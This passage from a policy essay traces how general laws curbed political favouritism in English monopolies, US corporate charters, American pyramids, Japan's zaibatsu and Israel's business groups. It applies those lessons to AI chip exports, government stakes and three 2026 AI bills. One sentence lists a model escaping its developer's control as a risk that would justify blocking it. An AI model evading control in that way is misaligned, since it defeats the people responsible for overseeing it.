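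Parliament cancelled these monopolies after Charles had to recall it in 1640. The statute reliably limited monarchs only once they could not govern for long without Parliament. Until then, the king decided who qualified for an exception, so he could grant monopolies much as he had before the law.

### Company charters in the American states

In the early United States, forming a corporation usually required a special act of the state legislature, called a charter. The charter might also give the corporation a local monopoly or the right to issue banknotes. Legislatures used charters to reward political favourites, as Lamoreaux and Novak describe. New York tried to limit this in 1821 by requiring a two-thirds vote for each charter, but that made charters scarcer and so more valuable to the party that controlled them.

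Charters also let states pay for banks and canals without raising taxes, a method Wallis (2005) calls "taxless finance" in *Constitutions, Corporations, and Corruption*. For example, a state might borrow $1 million at 5 per cent and buy shares in a new bank that paid 8 per cent. The state would make $30,000 a year after interest, as long as the bank did well. The bank would do better with few competitors, so the state had a financial reason to refuse charters to other banks.

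But if the bank stopped paying, taxpayers owed $50,000 a year. This happened on a huge scale after a financial crisis in the late 1830s, and by 1842 eight states and the territory of Florida had defaulted on their debts. Between 1842 and 1852, eleven states adopted new constitutions that changed both how they could borrow and how they chartered corporations. Wallis argues that they made both changes together to make taxless finance impossible.

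Hilt explains in *Corporation Law and the Shift toward Open Access* that under the new system, founders filed a certificate with a government office and had a corporation once officials recorded it. But legislatures still granted their supporters special charters with better terms, as Naomi Lamoreaux and John Joseph Wallis point out in a brief for the Cato Institute. Access to incorporation opened up significantly only when state constitutions banned special charters, and legislators lost much of their power over other economic favours only when constitutions also required all laws to be general. Indiana, which had defaulted after borrowing heavily for canals and railways, adopted both rules in 1851.

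Politicians may have given up something so useful because voters wanted the change. Voters faced new taxes to repay the debts, and they could elect the people who wrote the new constitutions. *The Political Economy of Corporate Charters* adds competition between states. In its model, the states that the crisis hit hardest changed first, to satisfy angry voters, and neighbouring states followed because they feared losing businesses to them. The crisis can therefore explain why the first states changed, and competition can explain why states that had never defaulted did so too.

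Wallis argues that the early state constitutions separated the branches of government partly to stop politicians from manipulating the economy for political advantage, but that this did not work. A governor and a legislature from the same party could still agree on which friends to reward, whereas a ban on special charters stopped them even when they agreed.

Many people worried that the rich would benefit most from corporations, so most early general laws placed heavy restrictions on them. Lamoreaux and Wallis argue that general laws made regulation easier, because a government can do little to regulate corporations when each one is the product of its own political deal.

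The reform has lasted for more than 170 years, and founders in any state can now set up a corporation by filing a form. But politicians found other favours to give, and states still offer individual companies large tax breaks to build a factory or data centre. The state constitutions do not bind Congress or the president, so the US government has no comparable duty to treat all firms alike when it licenses chips or buys shares.

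### The end of American pyramids

In a pyramid, an owner controls one company, which controls a second, which controls a third. If each stake is just over half, the owner controls the third company with about an eighth of the money invested in it, and a fourth company with about a sixteenth. By the early 1930s, eight holding companies with such pyramids controlled nearly three quarters of the privately owned US electricity industry.

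The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required electricity and gas groups to shrink to connected regional systems and removed most of the layers of holding companies between owners and utilities. It passed under unusually good conditions. The Depression had bankrupted Samuel Insull's utility companies and ruined many small investors, President Franklin Roosevelt wanted the law, and his party had huge majorities in Congress. Even so, the industry fought it with a campaign that included thousands of faked telegrams, and the Supreme Court did not fully uphold the break-up provisions until 1946.

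In *The Great Pyramids of America* (2019), Kandel, Kosenko, Morck and Yafeh used hand-collected ownership records to trace American business groups of all kinds from 1926 to 1950. Large pyramids were common at the start of that period, and about half resembled the family groups found in other countries today. Most disappeared during the 1940s, and few remained by 1950.

The 1935 law covered only utilities, so it cannot explain the whole decline. Congress also strengthened investors' rights, raised estate taxes, and began to tax the dividends that one company paid to another, which made every layer of a pyramid costly. Kandel and colleagues link the decline to this combination of reforms. The dividend tax was a general law in that no official had to decide which families to target.

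Congress repealed the utility law in 2005, but family pyramids have not returned to anywhere near their old scale in the United States. Founders such as Mark Zuckerberg instead keep control through shares with extra votes, which a law against pyramids would not affect.

### Japan's zaibatsu and Israel's business groups

The American occupation of Japan after the Second World War tried a much more drastic break-up. Family-controlled groups called zaibatsu had dominated the economy, and the largest four (Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda) held about a quarter of the capital of Japanese companies. The occupation dissolved their holding companies, took the families' shares and sold them to employees and the public, and barred many senior executives from their jobs. In return, the families got bonds, which inflation made nearly worthless.

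A Japanese government would probably not have done this. It was possible because a foreign army had authority over the country and blamed the zaibatsu for supporting the war. American priorities soon changed as the Cold War began and the United States wanted Japan to be a strong ally. Officials had marked 325 large companies for possible break-up under a 1947 law but acted against only 18.

Many of the old firms came back together within a few years of the occupation's end in 1952. Mitsubishi's trading company reunited in 1954 and Mitsui's in 1959. The firms in these new groups, called keiretsu, owned small stakes in one another and often borrowed from the same bank. But the families who had controlled the firms before the break-up never regained control, and Japan kept its ban on pure holding companies until 1997.

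Japan's rulers could still grant many favours. The government decided which companies could buy foreign currency and import technology, and it subsidised shipbuilding. Within two years of independence, new owners had taken up the same kind of exchange with the rulers. In 1954, prosecutors investigating bribes from shipping companies sought to arrest Eisaku Sato, a leading figure in the ruling party. Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida had his justice minister stop the arrest, and Sato later became prime minister.

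Israel's 2013 law came from ordinary politics. About 20 business groups, nearly all family-controlled, had accounted for around half the stock market's value. In the summer of 2011, hundreds of thousands of people protested against the high cost of living. Some of the largest groups were also struggling with debt and could not resist reform as strongly as before. Parliament passed the law in December 2013 with no votes against it.

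The law limited pyramids to two layers of listed companies and gave existing groups six years to comply. It also barred an owner from controlling both a large financial company and a large non-financial one. Some groups sold companies. Others bought out the minority shareholders of a company in the middle of the pyramid, which formally removed a layer but left the owner in control. The limits have outlasted several governments, but they are too recent to compare with the American case.

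Israel's law went further than a break-up by requiring officials to consider concentration before giving a large group a licence, but it still left the decision to them. In December 2015, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used a security exemption in another law to override competition concerns about a deal with the companies developing the country's largest gas fields. He argued that Israel needed the gas quickly, which was a reasonable aim, but the exemption let him decide when competition law applied.

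Prosecutors later charged Netanyahu with giving regulatory favours to Shaul Elovitch, who controlled the telecommunications company Bezeq and a news website, in return for friendly coverage on the site. Both men deny it. If the charge is true, the exchange continued for several years after the law passed, because the law had not removed the prime minister's power over telecommunications.

### Rules for chips, shares and contracts

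In all three countries, breaking up firms changed who owned them more than it changed the privileges rulers could offer. For AI, four kinds of rules could reduce what a ruler can offer or accept in return.

Chip exports are the clearest case for published rules. In 2022 and 2023, the US government set limits on chip performance that applied to every manufacturer. Nvidia responded by designing chips just below the limits, including the H20. A weakness of general rules is that firms can plan around them. In 2025, the government restricted the H20 by notifying Nvidia directly. Officials could instead have lowered the limit for everyone, and no company would have had to bargain with the president over its percentage.

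Officials sometimes need to refuse a sale because of secret intelligence about the buyer. They could still treat manufacturers equally by applying each refusal to Nvidia, AMD and every other seller. Buyers would still have a reason to seek favours, as critics suspect the UAE did. Publishing the criteria for buyers would help, as would letting a court or inspector see the secret evidence.

There is no complete list of the government's stakes in companies, and a public register would provide one. It would need to show the price of each stake, its voting rights, any promises the company made, and whether the officials involved owned shares in the company. Officials could still choose favourites, but a competitor could more easily find out that it had lost something and go to court.

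Governments can also buy AI from several suppliers through open competition. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. With four suppliers, no single owner can threaten to leave the military without AI, but officials can also punish one of them more easily, as happened to Anthropic. Competitive purchasing therefore needs a rule against excluding a supplier without evidence and a hearing. It also needs working substitutes. If the police in Tern's country would take a year to switch systems, a second contract would not reduce the founder's leverage much.

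Limits on officials' private dealings restrict what the ruler receives in a patronage deal. The main US criminal law on conflicts of interest covers most federal officials but not the president or vice-president. Congress could require both to sell their business interests, and bar companies owned by their close families from taking money from foreign governments. Under such a rule, the investors tied to Sheikh Tahnoon could not lawfully have bought their stake in World Liberty, whatever anyone intended. A determined ruler could still use a friend's company, but would have to trust the friend.

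### The bills before Congress

Three bills on advanced AI were before Congress or in draft in early December 2026. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. That power could protect the public, but also give a president a new way to trade favours with AI firms.

The government already has a version of this power without any of the bills. On 12 June 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its model Claude Fable 5. The order was so complex that Anthropic suspended access for all customers, according to the Cato Institute. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the decision a de facto licensing regime and criticises it for giving the company no due process, even if the security concern was justified. In August, five Democratic senators complained about unpredictable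 oversight and opaque standards (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A bill should therefore be compared with this improvised system rather than with having no government control over AI.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) set out the main differences between the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The last row of the table is an inference from those differences.

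| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What the government decides | Whether to block a dangerous model | Whether to approve each advanced model before release | What standards models must meet, and whether to block one |
| What an official could most easily trade | A decision not to block | A quick approval | A decision not to block, or a looser limit on a company's progress |

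Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act creates the most obvious opportunity for patronage, because a company can't release an advanced model until an official approves it. The official could hurt a company just by delaying approval. If a model would bring in $20 million a day, a 30-day delay would cost its developer $600 million, and a vindictive review can look the same from outside as a careful one. Hashim and colleagues think the bill in effect formalises what the Trump administration already does. It might still be an improvement if it replaced private understandings with published tests and deadlines.

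Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three. A developer could release a model unless the government stepped in, so an official would have fewer decisions to sell. But without such standards, a judge would find it harder to tell whether blocking one company's model was fair. The version introduced in July set requirements by developer size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte. That approach is closer to a general law than terms negotiated with each firm.

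Bullock warns that outside auditors whom AI companies choose and pay will compete to be lenient. The draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have had the regulator license auditors and set rules on their conflicts of interest. That is sensible, but an official who can revoke an auditor's licence has some influence over what the auditor finds.

The SAFE AI Act draft, from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to holding companies to common standards. Its sponsors promise due process and "targeted emergency authority" against serious and immediate dangers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But the timing is a problem because the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the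 secretary could halt a model before most of the rules for judging it applied.

The draft would also let the regulator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. A single limit for every developer would be a general law, but if the regulator negotiated limits company by company, a slightly looser one would be an extremely valuable favour because it could let a friendly company pull ahead of all its rivals. For anyone worried about a patronage deal, whether limits must be equal is probably the most important detail in any of the three bills, and a single sentence requiring equal limits would address much of that worry.

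A narrower draft bill that Anthropic has shown to lawmakers would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Thresholds like these give officials less discretion to trade for favors, although someone still has to estimate the risk. They also come from a company that the law would regulate, and the draft would override some state laws.

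Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other safety groups asked the Senate in September to let the government, rather than AI companies, set mandatory standards. This would give the government more power, but it doesn't have to conflict with limiting favours. A strict standard that every company must meet gives an official less to sell than a mild one that the official can waive. The early incorporation laws were likewise both general and restrictive.

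None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. This protection is useful because a company on good terms with the president would still have to comply with California's laws.

The bills would restrict companies more than they would restrict the regulator. Congress could amend them to require the regulator to apply the same published tests to every developer, make each decision by a deadline, and explain it in writing. It could also require fast court appeals and a public record of officials' contacts with the companies. It could ban waivers for individual firms too, since American legislatures kept trading charters for favors until their constitutions banned charters for individual firms.

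Trump could veto such limits on his own officials. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor, and it has just one. James I gave up his monopolies when he needed Parliament's money, and American legislatures gave up charters after their states defaulted. Congress could apply similar pressure through its control of federal spending, by attaching the limits to a budget that the president needs.
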